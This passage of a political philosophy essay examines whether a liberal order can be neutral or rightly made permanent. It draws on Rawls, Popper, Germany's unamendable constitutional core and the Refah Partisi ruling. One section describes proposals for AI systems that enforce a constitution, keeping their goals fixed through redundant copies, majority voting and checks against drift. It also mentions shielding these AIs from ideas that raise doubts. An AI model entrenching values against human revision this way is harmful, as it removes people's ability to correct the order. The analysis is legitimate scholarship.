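People who don't want wealth can turn it down, but that answer works better for a hermit than for Schwartz's socialist, who objects to the kind of society she has to live in. Rawls had two better replies. One is that wealth need not be private, since the members of a religious sect have some control over its property. The other, which he came to later, is to base the list on what people need as free and equal citizens, so that he no longer had to show that the goods were equally useful for every plan of life. Kymlicka also defends liberalism, distinguishing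 three versions of the charge that the liberal state favours individualistic lives and arguing that each misinterprets liberal theory. Still, Rawls's list now depends on an idea of citizenship that the elders of the valley might not share, since they may think of themselves as believers first and citizens second.

Piper points out that these objections assume that the people in the original position will later live in the society they choose and can regret the choice. A defender of Rawls could reject this assumption and treat the original position as a device for reasoning. MacAskill couldn't use that defence for a viatopia, or halfway society, because real people would build it and live in it.

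### The goods on MacAskill's list

In the Forethought essay on viatopia, MacAskill defines societal primary goods as things that would benefit a society "whatever futures people in that society are aiming towards". If this claim is taken literally, a single future that they don't help is enough to refute it. The goods he lists include abundance, technology, safety from war and catastrophe, and the ability to gain from trade. He separately lists keeping options open and reflecting on one's values as conditions that help a society steer towards the best futures. He doesn't describe these conditions as useful for every future, and they may favour some people over others.

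Abundance is more neutral than Nagel's objection might suggest, because a whole society holds it and can spend it on monasteries as easily as on yachts. It is more of a threat to communities held together by need, such as farmers who build one another's barns because nobody can afford a builder. They could agree to stay poor, but each family would have a reason to break the agreement.

Technology raises a further difficulty, because a society can't easily unlearn what it knows. Some people want a future in which nobody is able to redesign human embryos. For them, a society that has learned how to do it is worse, even if it promises not to. Easy communication also makes it harder for the valley to stay isolated, though better technology might one day let followers of the faith found a remote settlement of their own.

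MacAskill lists only the ability to gain from trade, so communities would be free not to trade. A socialist commune might gladly sell its grain and share the proceeds. But people who regard their land as sacred have much less to gain from being able to sell it. A village that refuses to trade may also become so much poorer than its neighbours that they can outbid it for more land.

Avoiding war and catastrophe comes closest to being neutral, because nearly everyone's plans depend on it. The exceptions are would-be conquerors and sects that want the world to end.

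Keeping options open helps anyone whose preferred future isn't currently winning, including the valley. It is worse for people who value commitment because commitment closes off alternatives. A couple who kept signed divorce papers in a drawer would have a different sort of marriage. A people who believe that a covenant binds their descendants also want some options closed.

Reflection is the least neutral item. MacAskill wants society to cultivate both the ability and the motivation to reflect on one's values. Many traditions value some kind of reflection, but a scholar in the valley might spend a lifetime arguing about the meaning of scripture and still consider it a sin to doubt scripture itself. If society encouraged the scholar's children to want to question everything, the faith might decline faster than it would from outside preaching alone. If society did so because it believed reflective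 people live better lives, the policy would also fail neutrality of justification.

MacAskill's best answer is probably to drop the phrase "whatever futures" and claim instead that the goods help with a very wide range of futures. Poverty, ignorance and war are bad for most communal lives too, so many communities would gain from their absence even if individualists gained more. A viatopia is also meant to be a halfway stage, so a society could use its wealth and knowledge to work out that a communal future was best, and then choose it.

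This answers much of the objection, but unequal gains matter more when ways of life compete for followers, because a small disadvantage can grow over generations until one disappears. If the halfway stage lasted for centuries, some communal ways of life might be gone before anyone got to choose them. MacAskill would also have to defend encouraging reflection even though some people reject it, on the grounds that it makes people more likely to find out what is good. That is a substantive claim about values, and some liberals are happy to make such claims.

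### Liberals who give up neutrality

Substantive values are hard to keep out of liberalism even in the easiest cases. In his 1994 review of *Political Liberalism*, Sandel asks how Rawls's theory could oppose slavery without presupposing some comprehensive moral view. Stephen Douglas, Abraham Lincoln's opponent in the 1858 debates, had wanted national politics to set aside the morality of slavery for the sake of peace, and Sandel asks how Rawls can avoid taking the same position.

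Patten defends neutrality by appealing to fair opportunity for self-determination, a value he accepts is not neutral. On his view, people should have a fair chance to pursue the way of life they actually value, whether or not it is a good one. This gives the state a strong reason to be neutral, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. Nagel's objection doesn't apply to this theory, because Patten doesn't claim that its starting point is neutral.

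Patten's neutrality doesn't extend to ways of life that are hostile to other people's self-determination. Patten argues that if their followers demanded neutral treatment, they would contradict themselves, because they want the state to deny others the same opportunity. But this argument works only against people who ask for neutrality. A theocrat who never wanted fair opportunities for anyone, and only wants the state to enforce the true religion, is being consistent. To answer the theocrat, liberals have to argue that self-determination matters more than living by the true religion, or that no ruler can be trusted to know which religion is true.

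Perfectionist liberals go further and base liberalism on a view of the good life. Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, credits Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* with joining liberalism to perfectionism, the view that the state should promote the good of its subjects. Raz argued that people need autonomy, and that autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options, which the state may act to secure. According to *Liberalism and the Ideal of the Good Life* (2009), Raz and Kymlicka both defend liberalism as an essential element in human flourishing.

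Raz can answer Nagel and Schwartz more directly than Rawls could. *Liberalism, Communitarianism, and the Politics of Identity* explains that Raz counted collective goods and communal values as part of the good life. A state that followed Raz could protect a town's shared day of rest because it is valuable, without pretending it is equally useful to everyone.

The valley does less well, because if autonomy is part of a good life, a faith that depends on never hearing the alternatives looks like a worse way to live. The state may then have reason to encourage people to leave that faith. Patten objects that some people will always stay. They help pay for the encouragement, and their way of life gets harder as others leave, because a shrinking community struggles to keep its institutions going. Mang replies in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* that a moderate policy need only coerce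 people indirectly, by spending tax money. Mang argues that citizens' welfare can justify this and that it isn't necessarily unfair to any group.

Mang's reply is plausible for something like an opera subsidy over one lifetime, but over very long periods a gentle policy can have drastic effects. Suppose a community of 10,000 would have grown by 1% per generation, but a small subsidy for other ways of life makes it shrink by 1% instead. Hardly anyone would notice the difference within a lifetime. After 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, the community would be extinct, whereas without the subsidy it would have had about 200 million members.

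Other liberals want to set limits without saying much about which of the remaining lives are better. In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, the political philosopher Rebecca Lowe defends "bounded pluralism", a liberalism in which "many things go" rather than "anything goes". Lowe argues that there are many good ways to live, but spending your life enslaving other people isn't one of them, and that liberals can say so because they hold that freedom has objective value. Lowe answers the complaint that voters could vote democracy away by saying that the country would then no longer be a democracy. This shows that democracy is a coherent idea, but it doesn't help against the lock-in charge, whose second premise is that an order can stay liberal only by keeping illiberal values from power.

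Liberals who drop neutrality have to give the critic an argument that the values they want to make permanent are the right ones, instead of showing that their order treats all ways of life alike. They should also say what would change their minds, and how a society built on those values could change if it found they were wrong.

How hard this is depends on what they want to lock in. The case against slavery is about as strong as moral arguments get, and few people would object to a lock-in that only kept slavery from coming back. It is much harder to show that autonomy belongs in every good life, including the lives of people in the valley who have never wanted it. Lowe's limits might leave the valley alone as long as nobody was kept there by force, but a state that promoted autonomy for its own sake would have a reason to interfere even if everyone wanted to stay.

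## Whether an open society may protect itself from change

Liberals who admit that their order isn't neutral can still argue that it makes permanent only the means by which people change their minds, such as free speech and elections, and leaves every view of the good life open to revision. MacAskill's lock-in paradox depends on a similar idea, that some institutions are worth locking in because they keep other things open.

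### The second-order defence

The defence has three premises.

1. Fixing a value permanently is objectionable only if it stops people from discovering and reversing their mistakes about what is good.
2. Liberal pluralism fixes only second-order values, not a view of the good life.
3. Those second-order values help people discover and reverse their mistakes about what is good.

If all three are true, a permanent liberal order lacks the feature that makes other lock-ins objectionable. Considerable evidence supports the third. Over the past century, voters in many democracies have reversed their laws on divorce, homosexuality and the death penalty without giving up elections. Someone who came to doubt the creed of a permanent theocracy would have no comparable way to act on that doubt.

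The second premise is misleading, because liberal second-order values have rivals. Some people think a society should settle moral questions by asking its elders, that nobody may alter a revealed law, or that each religion should run its own courts. These are also values about how people may hold and change their values. A liberal order keeps them from power as firmly as it does any view of the good life, so liberals have to argue that their own are better at exposing mistakes.

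Open societies may well be better at correcting mistakes in general and still miss some. If elections reward politicians who help living voters at the expense of people born 200 years later, the voters who would have to notice this mistake gain from it, and the people who lose from it can't vote yet. A liberal order might correct thousands of other mistakes but never this one, because the elections it uses to correct mistakes are the cause.

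### Whether error correction could be the error

A society can use its procedures for correcting mistakes to improve those procedures. In the 1990s, after referendums held under the old rules, New Zealand's voters replaced their electoral system with a more proportional one. They kept holding elections but changed a method they had concluded was wrong.

People could conclude through error correction that they should stop correcting errors, which is hard to imagine but not contradictory. A person who gets up ten times a night to check the stove may realize after careful thought that the checking is the problem. A society might conclude, after long and free debate, that constant debate makes people miserable or keeps reopening questions they had already answered well. Liberals accept a small version of this when they refuse to let voters reconsider slavery at each election.

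But someone who stops checking the stove can start again after a fire, whereas a society that closes its newspapers and cancels its elections loses much of its ability to discover the mistake. That is the best reason to treat error correction differently from other values. People should therefore be far more certain before they abolish elections than before they raise a tax, though it doesn't follow that they could never be certain enough.

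Evidence might also be hard to find. Popper thought voters can judge a government because they have lived through its term. If every country had held elections for a million years, nobody would have lived without them, and the case against elections would have to come from theory or very old records.

Most people might still become convinced that the liberal order should end. If the constitution let them vote it away, its openness would last only until a majority first turned against it, but stopping them would exempt one value from the revision that liberals expect of all the others.

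### Popper's paradoxes

Popper described a version of this dilemma as three related paradoxes in the notes to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. The paradox of freedom is that if nobody restrains anybody, bullies are free to enslave the meek. The paradox of tolerance is that a society that tolerates even the intolerant, and won't defend itself against them, cannot stay tolerant. The paradox of democracy is that a majority may choose a tyrant to rule.

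Popper thought that suppressing intolerant views "would certainly be most unwise" as long as rational argument can counter them and public opinion can keep them in check. But he claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their leaders may refuse to argue, forbid followers to listen to arguments and teach them to reply with "fists or pistols". Mounk argues in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* that Popper did not advocate censorship, and Popper's condition for suppression supports him. But Popper also wrote that any movement preaching intolerance puts itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance should be a crime, as incitement to murder is. A government that wanted to ban a lot of speech could cite those sentences and ignore the condition.

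It is unclear how the condition applies to the faith in the valley, whose members refuse to hear rival teachings but threaten nobody. If Popper meant it to cover only people who both refuse argument and turn to force, the state should leave the valley's believers alone. His summary supports that reading, since he wanted a government that tolerates everyone who is prepared to tolerate others.

Popper traced the paradox of democracy back to Plato and said that majorities had chosen tyrants several times. Democrats whose basic principle is majority rule must then both oppose the tyrant, because the principle condemns any other kind of rule, and accept the tyrant, because the majority made that choice. Popper found the same fault in other answers to the question of who should rule. If the wisest person rules, that person might wisely decide that the best person should rule instead, and the best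 person might hand power to the majority. He added that the only consistent answer of this type is to give power to someone absolutely determined to keep it.

He avoided the paradox by basing democracy instead on a decision to resist tyranny, by which he meant any government that people can't remove without a revolution. In his account, democrats accept majority votes to make the institutions work, but they don't have to think that the majority is right. If a majority destroys those institutions, democrats learn only that no method of preventing tyranny is foolproof, and they can keep fighting it without contradicting themselves.

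This makes the democrat's position consistent, but it still exempts one value from revision. Popper held that even a bad policy in a democracy is preferable to submitting to a tyranny, "however wise or benevolent", provided that people can still work for peaceful change. One of his reasons was that even if a dictator stayed excellent without any checks, the next one might not be. That reason would be weaker if the dictator never died, as might happen with an AI system, and people who rely on that reason should be willing to reconsider their position in that case.

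Popper's exemption is also milder than an unchangeable law. He was describing what democrats should be determined to do, and he expected them to fail sometimes. In his 1988 article for The Economist, he wrote that it is hard, if not impossible, to construct a constitution that safeguards against mistakes. He noted that the Athenians knew a popular vote could give a leader tyrannical powers, so they banished people as a precaution, without trying them or considering them guilty. Modern democracies have similar precautions against constitutional amendments and political parties.

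### Germany's unamendable core

Germany's parliament can amend most of the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, by a two-thirds majority in each chamber. But under Article 79(3), no majority can change the principles in Articles 1 and 20 or abolish the federal structure. The drafters had seen the Nazis come to power within a democracy and use its laws to end it.

The protected principles cover more than the means of changing one's mind. Article 1 makes human dignity "inviolable", in the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's translation. Article 20 makes Germany a "democratic and social federal state" and derives all state authority from the people, according to the translation in *Basic Rights*, an extract from the Basic Law by bpb, Germany's civic education agency. Free elections require a democratic state, but a centralised country with hardly any welfare state could also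 hold them. Human dignity limits what people may do to one another however they vote. If Germany is typical, liberal societies that choose to make principles permanent will also want to include some of their views about justice.

Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the provisions it protects from amendment. But if parliament could repeal it like any other article, parliament could then change Article 1, so lawyers usually assume that such bans also rule out their own repeal.

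Somebody also has to decide what the protected principles include. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the European Union, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that the people's representatives have no mandate to change those principles. Niedobitek (2009) explains that the Court also took article 79(3) to guarantee Germany's existence as a sovereign state. In his view, the judges were trying to consolidate their court's power of final review. Whether or not he is right, judges can read more into an unamendable clause over time, and parliament cannot overrule them.

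The Court did allow Germany to give up its sovereignty and join a European federal state if the German people freely adopted a new constitution, as Niedobitek reports. If the same route were open for giving up democracy, article 79(3) would bind parliament but not the people as a whole. They could then freely adopt a constitution under which they might no longer be free.

Tremmel argues in *Constitutions as non-tyrannical contracts between generations* that a constitution can be tyrannical if it places the will of dead people above that of the living. This objection is hard to make against the Basic Law at present, since there is little sign that most Germans want to repeal its protection of human dignity. It would be much stronger if most of them did, but that is also when the clause preventing repeal would first have an effect.

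### The dissolution of Refah Partisi

In Turkey the law overruled living voters. Refah Partisi, the Welfare Party, won about 22% of the vote and 158 seats in December 1995, making it the largest party in parliament. Its chairman, Necmettin Erbakan, became prime minister the next summer in a coalition with a centre-right party. In January 1998 Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved Refah, ruling that it was a centre of activities against secularism.

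The party's leaders complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the Court's Grand Chamber held unanimously that Turkey had not violated their freedom of association. A smaller chamber had reached the same result in 2001 by four votes to three. According to the case database Law and Pluralism, the judgment was an important departure from earlier cases, in which Turkey had dissolved parties mainly for threatening the country's unity and the Court had found a violation every time.

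The European Court of Human Rights protects a party that wants to change a country's constitution only if the party uses legal and democratic means and the change itself is compatible with fundamental democratic principles. A party can therefore lose its protection because of what it proposes, even if it relies entirely on votes and arguments.

The Court accepted three grounds for the dissolution:

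- Erbakan had told parliament in 1993 that citizens should be able to choose among several legal systems, within a framework of general principles.
- Several of the party's members of parliament wanted to introduce sharia, or Islamic law.
- Some members had spoken of using force to gain or keep power, and the leaders had not promptly distanced themselves from them.

Popper's condition fits the remarks about force, but it doesn't obviously fit the other two grounds. Refah's politicians argued for their views in parliament and at elections, where Popper wanted opponents to answer intolerant people.

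The first ground is also a problem for the second-order defence. Erbakan's proposal was about who decides which rules apply to whom, and he presented it as a way for people of different faiths to live in peace. The Ottoman Empire had let religious communities keep their own laws, under what historians call the millet system. The Court objected that people would have rights as members of a religious movement instead of as individuals, and that the state must secure individual rights even for those who would waive them. It also said that treating people differently by religion throughout public and private law would be discriminatory. These are serious objections, but in making them the Court was choosing between two second-order values.

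The Court objected that sharia is "stable and invariable", with no place for political pluralism or the constant evolution of public freedoms. The Court's second condition could also be called stable and invariable, because it puts fundamental democratic principles beyond the reach of party politics. The Court could reasonably answer that democracy leaves nearly everything else free to vary and that a state under sharia would not, though this depends on how much sharia leaves open. Judge Kovler agreed with the result but complained that parts of the reasoning lacked nuance. He pointed out that modern constitutional law sometimes lets members of minorities have their own personal status, and said that it is easier to reject such a compromise from the outset than to work one out.

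The Court also held that a state need not wait for a dangerous party to take power. It cited Refah's 35% in the local elections of November 1996 and a January 1997 poll that gave the party 38% in an immediate general election and possibly 67% in one about four years later. The party's growing popularity therefore strengthened the case for dissolving it. Kovler found it strange that a legal judgment cited opinion polls. A forecast four years ahead is weak evidence, but if it had been right, Turkey would have been close to Popper's paradox of democracy, with a large majority choosing a party that might have ended majority rule.

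Neither Refah's constitution nor its coalition programme contained a plan to change the political order in undemocratic ways. The Court relied on speeches because, it said, parties with such aims have sometimes hidden them until they were in power. A state that waits for proof may therefore wait too long. But acting on suspicion will sometimes mean dissolving a party that would have governed for a term, lost an election and left office. Dissolving parties early is a poor method of error correction in this respect, because nobody can find out what a dissolved party would have done in power.

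The procedure was open to criticism too. Turkish law had counted a party as a centre of unconstitutional activities only if courts had convicted its members of crimes. The Constitutional Court struck down that requirement a week before it dissolved Refah. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law wrote in its commentary on the case that a manoeuvre by the Turkish court raised due process concerns, presumably referring to this decision.

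None of this came close to a lock-in. Three of the leaders lost some political rights for five years, and 152 of the party's members of parliament kept their seats. The dissolution did not keep former Refah politicians from power. Some of them, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, helped found a new party, the AKP, which won the election of November 2002, three months before the Grand Chamber gave its judgment. The AKP presented itself as conservative rather than Islamist, so the dissolution may have changed what such politicians were willing to propose.

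### Constitutions that AI systems enforce

Voters and politicians can work around a court because courts need other people to carry out their decisions. Popper observed in *The Open Society And Its Enemies* that even the most powerful tyrant depends on "his secret police, his henchmen and his hangmen". If nearly every German wanted to be rid of article 79(3), judges would have trouble finding police willing to enforce it.

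AI systems could remove that dependence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a government, company or alliance that dominates the world militarily and wants to make a constitution permanent. It already has artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well as a person. It would take four steps to make the constitution permanent.

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
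2. It gives that system the power to enforce it. The AI might run the country itself. Or all military and police robots might obey the constitution by design, stop anyone from building robots that don't, and consult the AI when they disagree about what the constitution means.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AI from time to time to check that the working systems, which keep learning, still have the goals they started with.

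MacAskill compares the fourth step to Americans being able to ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the Constitution means.

A few copies can protect well against random damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in some period, independently of the others, and the system follows the majority. The chance that most copies are corrupted is then about one in 3,400 with three copies and one in 100,000 with five. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having many AI systems vote in this way on difficult decisions, so that random changes in their values cancel out.

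In engineering, error correction protects stored data by restoring the original whenever something changes it, which is nearly the opposite of what Popper wanted. If the original contained a moral mistake, every copy would contain it too, and error correction would remove any improvement along with the damage.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an extreme case. An institution might find that some of its AI systems have begun to doubt its founding principles. It could investigate why, but a very conservative institution could instead keep its systems away from whatever prompted the doubts, and even halt progress in philosophy. Finnveden et al. hope this would be uncommon. For a liberal constitution it would be self-defeating, because the AI would be defending free inquiry while nobody, or at least no AI system with any power, was allowed to question the constitution.

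AI enforcement would also do much of what liberals want. Coups often succeed because soldiers join them or refuse to stop them, and machines built to uphold the constitution would do neither. But they would be just as effective against a justified revolution. They would also require surveillance, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution might need only enough to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling space beyond its control. That might leave most private freedoms intact in a liberal order, but people could no longer leave the order or build an alternative strong enough to threaten it.

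The scheme depends on giving AI systems the intended goals and keeping those goals stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that this can be done than they are of the rest of their argument, though they know of no convincing objection to complete stability. An AI that misunderstood the constitution it enforced would lock in something nobody chose.

### Who chooses the endorsed sources of change

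A constitution can allow what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection, so it need not lock everything in. An AI might enforce a constitution against coups, bribery, invasion and its own drift, but immediately obey any amendment voters made. They point out that this could require some of the same procedures as locking in much more specific values, so the constitution's designers would have to leave out whatever might prevent progress.

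This is more attractive than a constitution that nobody can change, and probably the best version of the second-order defence for the distant future. But someone has to draw up the list of endorsed sources. Liberals would put voting and argument on it. A devout community might add revelation, or the rulings of its scholars, and leave out voting. Whoever controls the AI when it takes over enforcement chooses the list, and everyone who lives later can bring about change only in those ways.

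Naming the sources of change also leaves most of the decisions open. If voting is a source, the founders have to say who may vote, how large a majority must be, who decides what goes on the ballot, and whether a vote counts if the voters heard only one side. Moral reflection is even harder to define. A believer who prays for guidance for ten years and then changes her mind has reflected in some sense, but an AI trained by secular philosophers might not count it as reflection. If voters wanted one thing and careful reflection led to another, the AI would also need a rule for deciding between them.

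Important changes have come from sources that no founder endorsed. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, amendments needed the consent of every state. The convention of 1787 ignored this rule and provided that a new constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it. An AI that faithfully enforced the Articles would have stopped the convention, and the liberal constitution that MacAskill uses as an example of persistent values would not exist. The same AI would also have stopped anyone who tried to replace the Articles with a monarchy.

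The founders could let people use the sources already on the list to change it. Voters could then add revelation or remove moral reflection, but they could also vote to end voting. If the founders forbid this, the list has one permanent item, like the provisions that article 79(3) protects. The proposal reduces what an order has to exempt from revision, perhaps to a single rule, but doesn't eliminate the exemption.

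### Weaker protections

Societies have less drastic ways to protect a rule, and most of them give up some security in return for an easier way out.

Supermajority requirements are the most common safeguard against change. If changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the votes, slightly more than a third can keep any rule in it, good or bad. When Chile returned to democracy, its constitution still provided for appointed senators and military autonomy, and defenders of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship could keep these provisions for years. A supermajority may also be easier to win than the drafters expected. In Hungary in 2010, the party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with just over half of the votes, and used them to write its convictions into a new constitution.

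Delays allow a change only if people want it for long enough. Suppose that elections take place every four years, and that each has a 1% chance of producing a majority that would abolish elections. If one such majority is enough, elections will continue for about 400 years on average. If the constitution requires three in a row, and each election is independent of the others, the average rises to about four million years.

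But elections aren't independent, because people who want something this year usually still want it four years later. If each such majority has an 80% chance of winning the next election, 64% of them will win three in a row, and the order will last only a little over 600 years on average. Delay therefore protects the order well against passing moods but badly against settled convictions. Liberals who care most about error correction should be fairly content with this, because a conviction that survives years of open debate is more likely than a passing mood to correct an error. Those who want their order to last for millions of years would need a stronger protection than delay.

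A sunset clause makes a rule lapse unless people renew it, so the rule lasts only if the living endorse it. This would answer Tremmel's worry about the dead. But putting a sunset clause on elections seems risky, since a deadlocked parliament could end them by failing to act. Canada instead puts the time limit on exceptions to constitutional rights. Parliament and the provincial legislatures can pass laws that override certain rights, but each override expires after five years unless they renew it. Since elections must take place at least that often, voters can judge the politicians responsible before any renewal. Legislatures cannot use this power to override the right to vote.

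Another option is to forbid only irreversible acts. A majority could then do almost anything that a later majority could undo. Voters might give religious courts power over marriage for ten years, or let the valley keep out broadcasters, provided people could later change their minds. This rule protects less than the Strasbourg court's second condition, and it would probably have allowed a trial period for Erbakan's plural legal systems. It is also close to what Popper cared about most, the ability to remove a government without bloodshed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that many groups might agree on preventing certain outcomes from ever happening, such as the use of weapons that could end civilisation or the lock-in of bad and inflexible values.

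It is hard to say what counts as irreversible. Cancelling all future elections plainly does, if those in power can enforce it. Letting a language die out probably does, and educating a generation of children in a single faith, or in none, may too. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid much of ordinary life if it covered all these cases, but would miss many permanent losses if it covered only elections. Whoever decided which changes the rule covered would have much the same power as the judges who interpret article 79(3).

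Applied consistently, the rule would also stop liberals from making their own constitution permanent, but they could still use AI enforcement for a limited time. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill suggests that countries could have AI systems enforce treaties between them if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. He says that such treaties need not last indefinitely. AI systems could enforce a constitution in the same way, preventing coups and other irreversible acts for fifty years and then standing down unless voters renewed their mandate. If every generation renewed it for a million years, the order would still be a lock-in on the definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use, because it would have been so likely to continue. But each generation would have had a real chance to end it, which article 79(3) does not give to a German parliament.

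## Illiberal communities and diversity among societies

Even a constitution that every generation renews sets one body of rules for everyone who lives under it. Liberals who dislike this could let whole societies differ, including over whether to be liberal. The faith in the valley could survive as a minority in a country with free speech if it had a special arrangement, such as owning all the land around it. Or the valley could be a separate country with its own laws and a closed border. A world can therefore have many ways of life within one liberal order, or many orders, some of them illiberal.

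The difference between diversity within a society and diversity among societies matters because the charge of lock-in is about the values of the powerful. A single worldwide liberal order may still be a lock-in even if it contains a thousand faiths. A world of forty liberal countries and ten theocracies is not, even if life in the forty is much the same.

Variety among political orders can come with war. MacAskill admires China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when Confucians, Daoists and many others competed for influence. Schliesser points out that historians also call this time the Warring States period, and that Renaissance Italy likewise combined new ideas with constant war. He thinks the absence of empire helps a variety of values survive, though he doesn't think variety requires permanent war.

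### Whether value pluralism supports liberalism

Many liberals who care about diversity start from value pluralism, the view that there are many real goods and no single correct ranking of them. Isaiah Berlin made the idea famous. Unlike relativists, pluralists think that some ways of life are bad for anyone. Yumatle (2015), in *Pluralism*, adds that relativists see value conflicts as arising between cultures, while pluralists see them as arising among the values themselves. A person can therefore face such a conflict within a single culture, and will lose something whichever way she chooses.

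Pluralists say that such goods are incommensurable. The political philosopher John Gray uses Raz's definition, as Mises Review explains. Two valuable options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other, and there is or could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Suppose that a nun's life is no better or worse than a scholar's. If the two lives were exactly equal, a slightly better library would make the scholar's life better than the nun's. If it wouldn't, the lives are not equal, and they can't both be measured on a common scale.

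In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, the political theorist William Galston uses this view to argue for a liberal state. If no way of life is best for everyone, a government can't justify forcing one on its citizens by saying that it is best. Galston concludes that any policy relying on a single conception of the good is presumptively illegitimate. He calls the freedom to live by one's own understanding of what gives life meaning expressive liberty. The presumption in its favour covers both individuals and groups, and a state that wants to restrict it has to justify doing so. A church may therefore reserve its offices for men, even though a business may not.

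Galston allows three kinds of reason to override the presumption. First, people need common rules to live side by side. Second, states must prevent the great evils, such as tyranny, genocide and mass starvation, so a "neo-Aztec cult" could not practise human sacrifice. Third, a free state may defend itself against destruction. He also accepts that many constitutions would meet these conditions and that none is rationally preferable to all the others.

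The philosopher Richard Arneson replies in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism* (2009) that incommensurability is no reason to tolerate different ways of life. Suppose a government forces every monk to become a musician, and neither life is better than the other. The government can't claim to have improved the monks' lives, but the monks can't complain that their new lives are worth less. If the policy is wrong, it is wrong because the monks didn't want it, suffered from it, or had a right to choose. Someone who believes that one way of life is best could give the same reasons.

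Arneson seems right about the logic. If goods are incommensurable, a government loses one justification for coercion, but it needs a justification only if coercion is objectionable to begin with. Galston could add that premise, and most people would accept it, but it is what makes the argument liberal, and it doesn't follow from pluralism. A pluralist who thinks that obedience or solidarity is as real a good as liberty may see no reason to presume in favour of liberty. The American Prospect's *Liberal Pluralism*, a review of Galston's earlier book, similarly complains that he asks people to weigh many considerations against one another but puts "a heavy thumb" on the scales in favour of particular communities.

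Pluralism also fits awkwardly with the groups Galston wants to protect. The Amish don't raise their children to see other ways of life as real options. In *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, Weinstock argues that a pluralist has to regard such people as mistaken about value and would presumably like them to change their minds.

Weinstock also doubts that differences between groups reflect underlying differences in values. He imagines an island, Homogenea, where everyone has the same ancestors, language and church. Half the islanders want men to be free to wear a religious headdress in public, and the other half want to keep it for worship and festivals. The legislature has to make one rule for everyone, and it bans the headdress in schools. Some of the pious then start their own church, and a century later a court gives its members an exemption. The disagreement over piety and civic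 duty existed from the start, but nobody could ask for a group exemption until there was a separate group. If Weinstock is right, a state can't work out which communities to accommodate from a list of real goods.

Another argument from pluralism to liberalism is that if many goods are real, perhaps a society with room for more of them is better, and liberal societies have room for a great many. George Crowder defended an argument of this kind in *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002). But it supports variety among societies at least as well as variety within one. Suppose every liberal society can realise the same seven goods, and a warrior aristocracy can realise three, two of which liberal societies cannot. Replacing one of fifty liberal societies with an aristocracy would then raise the number of goods realised across all fifty from seven to nine.

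In *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism (And Two Cheers for Classical Liberalism)*, Baltzly (2014) gives an example of a good that liberal democracy excludes. A life of courtly virtue and chivalry might be valuable, but it needs more inequality than any modern democracy would allow. Anyone whose only aim was to have as many goods as possible would keep at least one aristocracy. Hardly anyone wants this, presumably because only a minority of people in an aristocracy are aristocrats.

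### Gray's conclusion that liberalism is one way of life among several

Gray accepts that some illiberal orders are legitimate. In *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?*, Rossi (2017) explains Gray's distinction between two "faces" of liberalism, the hope that people will reach a rational consensus on the best way of life and "the search for terms of peace among different ways of life". Gray thinks that theories of rights such as Rawls's belong with the hope for consensus, even though their defenders present them as neutral. He argues that when two rights conflict, a judge has to weigh the interests they protect, which requires some view of human well-being.

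Gray therefore settles for a modus vivendi, an arrangement that people accept because it lets them live together, whatever they think of one another's values. It may include both liberal and illiberal ways of life, as the London Review of Books (2001) noted in its review of his book. Rossi thinks this approach deals with moral diversity better than the usual defences of liberalism do, but that under it liberalism would lose its privileged position over other kinds of regime. Liberal institutions would be justified where they kept the peace, but could have no special claim elsewhere. If so, it would be hard to justify keeping the whole world liberal for millions of years.

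Galston's best answer to Gray is to ask, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberal Pluralism*, "Why should B agree to serve simply as a means to A's well-being?" If A is the chivalrous knight, B is the peasant who feeds the horse. The knight's life may contain a real good, but that gives the peasant no reason to put up with the arrangement. This is a strong objection to aristocracies that force people to stay. It depends on the idea that an order has to be acceptable to each person in it. Many aristocrats would have denied this, but it is much easier to defend than the claim that everyone should live autonomously.

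The reviewer then puts the same question to Galston, who considers infant circumcision an unproblematic religious practice even though the parents are making a decision about someone else's body. A group that lives by its own values usually includes people, such as these infants, who never chose them.

Other critics think that Gray exaggerates. Crowder (1998), in *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism*, accepts that Gray's argument damages some traditional defences of liberalism but thinks it damages recent ones much less. Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, replies that in today's world a tolerable compromise of this kind would be more liberal than Gray expects. This is plausible for a large city, where people of many faiths share streets, employers and courts, and need rules that none of them finds intolerable. It is less obvious for groups that live apart, who may keep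 the peace by not protecting one another's dissenters.

Gray's peace also imposes coexistence on people who may reject it. Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, imagines a member of a warrior class who would rather dominate others, or die fighting, than coexist with them. Even peaceful groups disagree about what counts as interference. The valley's elders might regard a radio signal as an intrusion, while the broadcaster might object to their jamming it. Ferrara wants to place modus vivendi within a liberal view of legitimacy, so that liberal and non-liberal groups can coexist without oppression, both within and between states. This would protect more people than Gray's version does, but someone would have to decide what counts as oppression, and on Ferrara's approach liberal principles would guide that decision.

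### What three designs impose on everyone

Several philosophers have tried to design an order that leaves room for illiberal communities. Their designs differ in what they require of people who reject liberal values.

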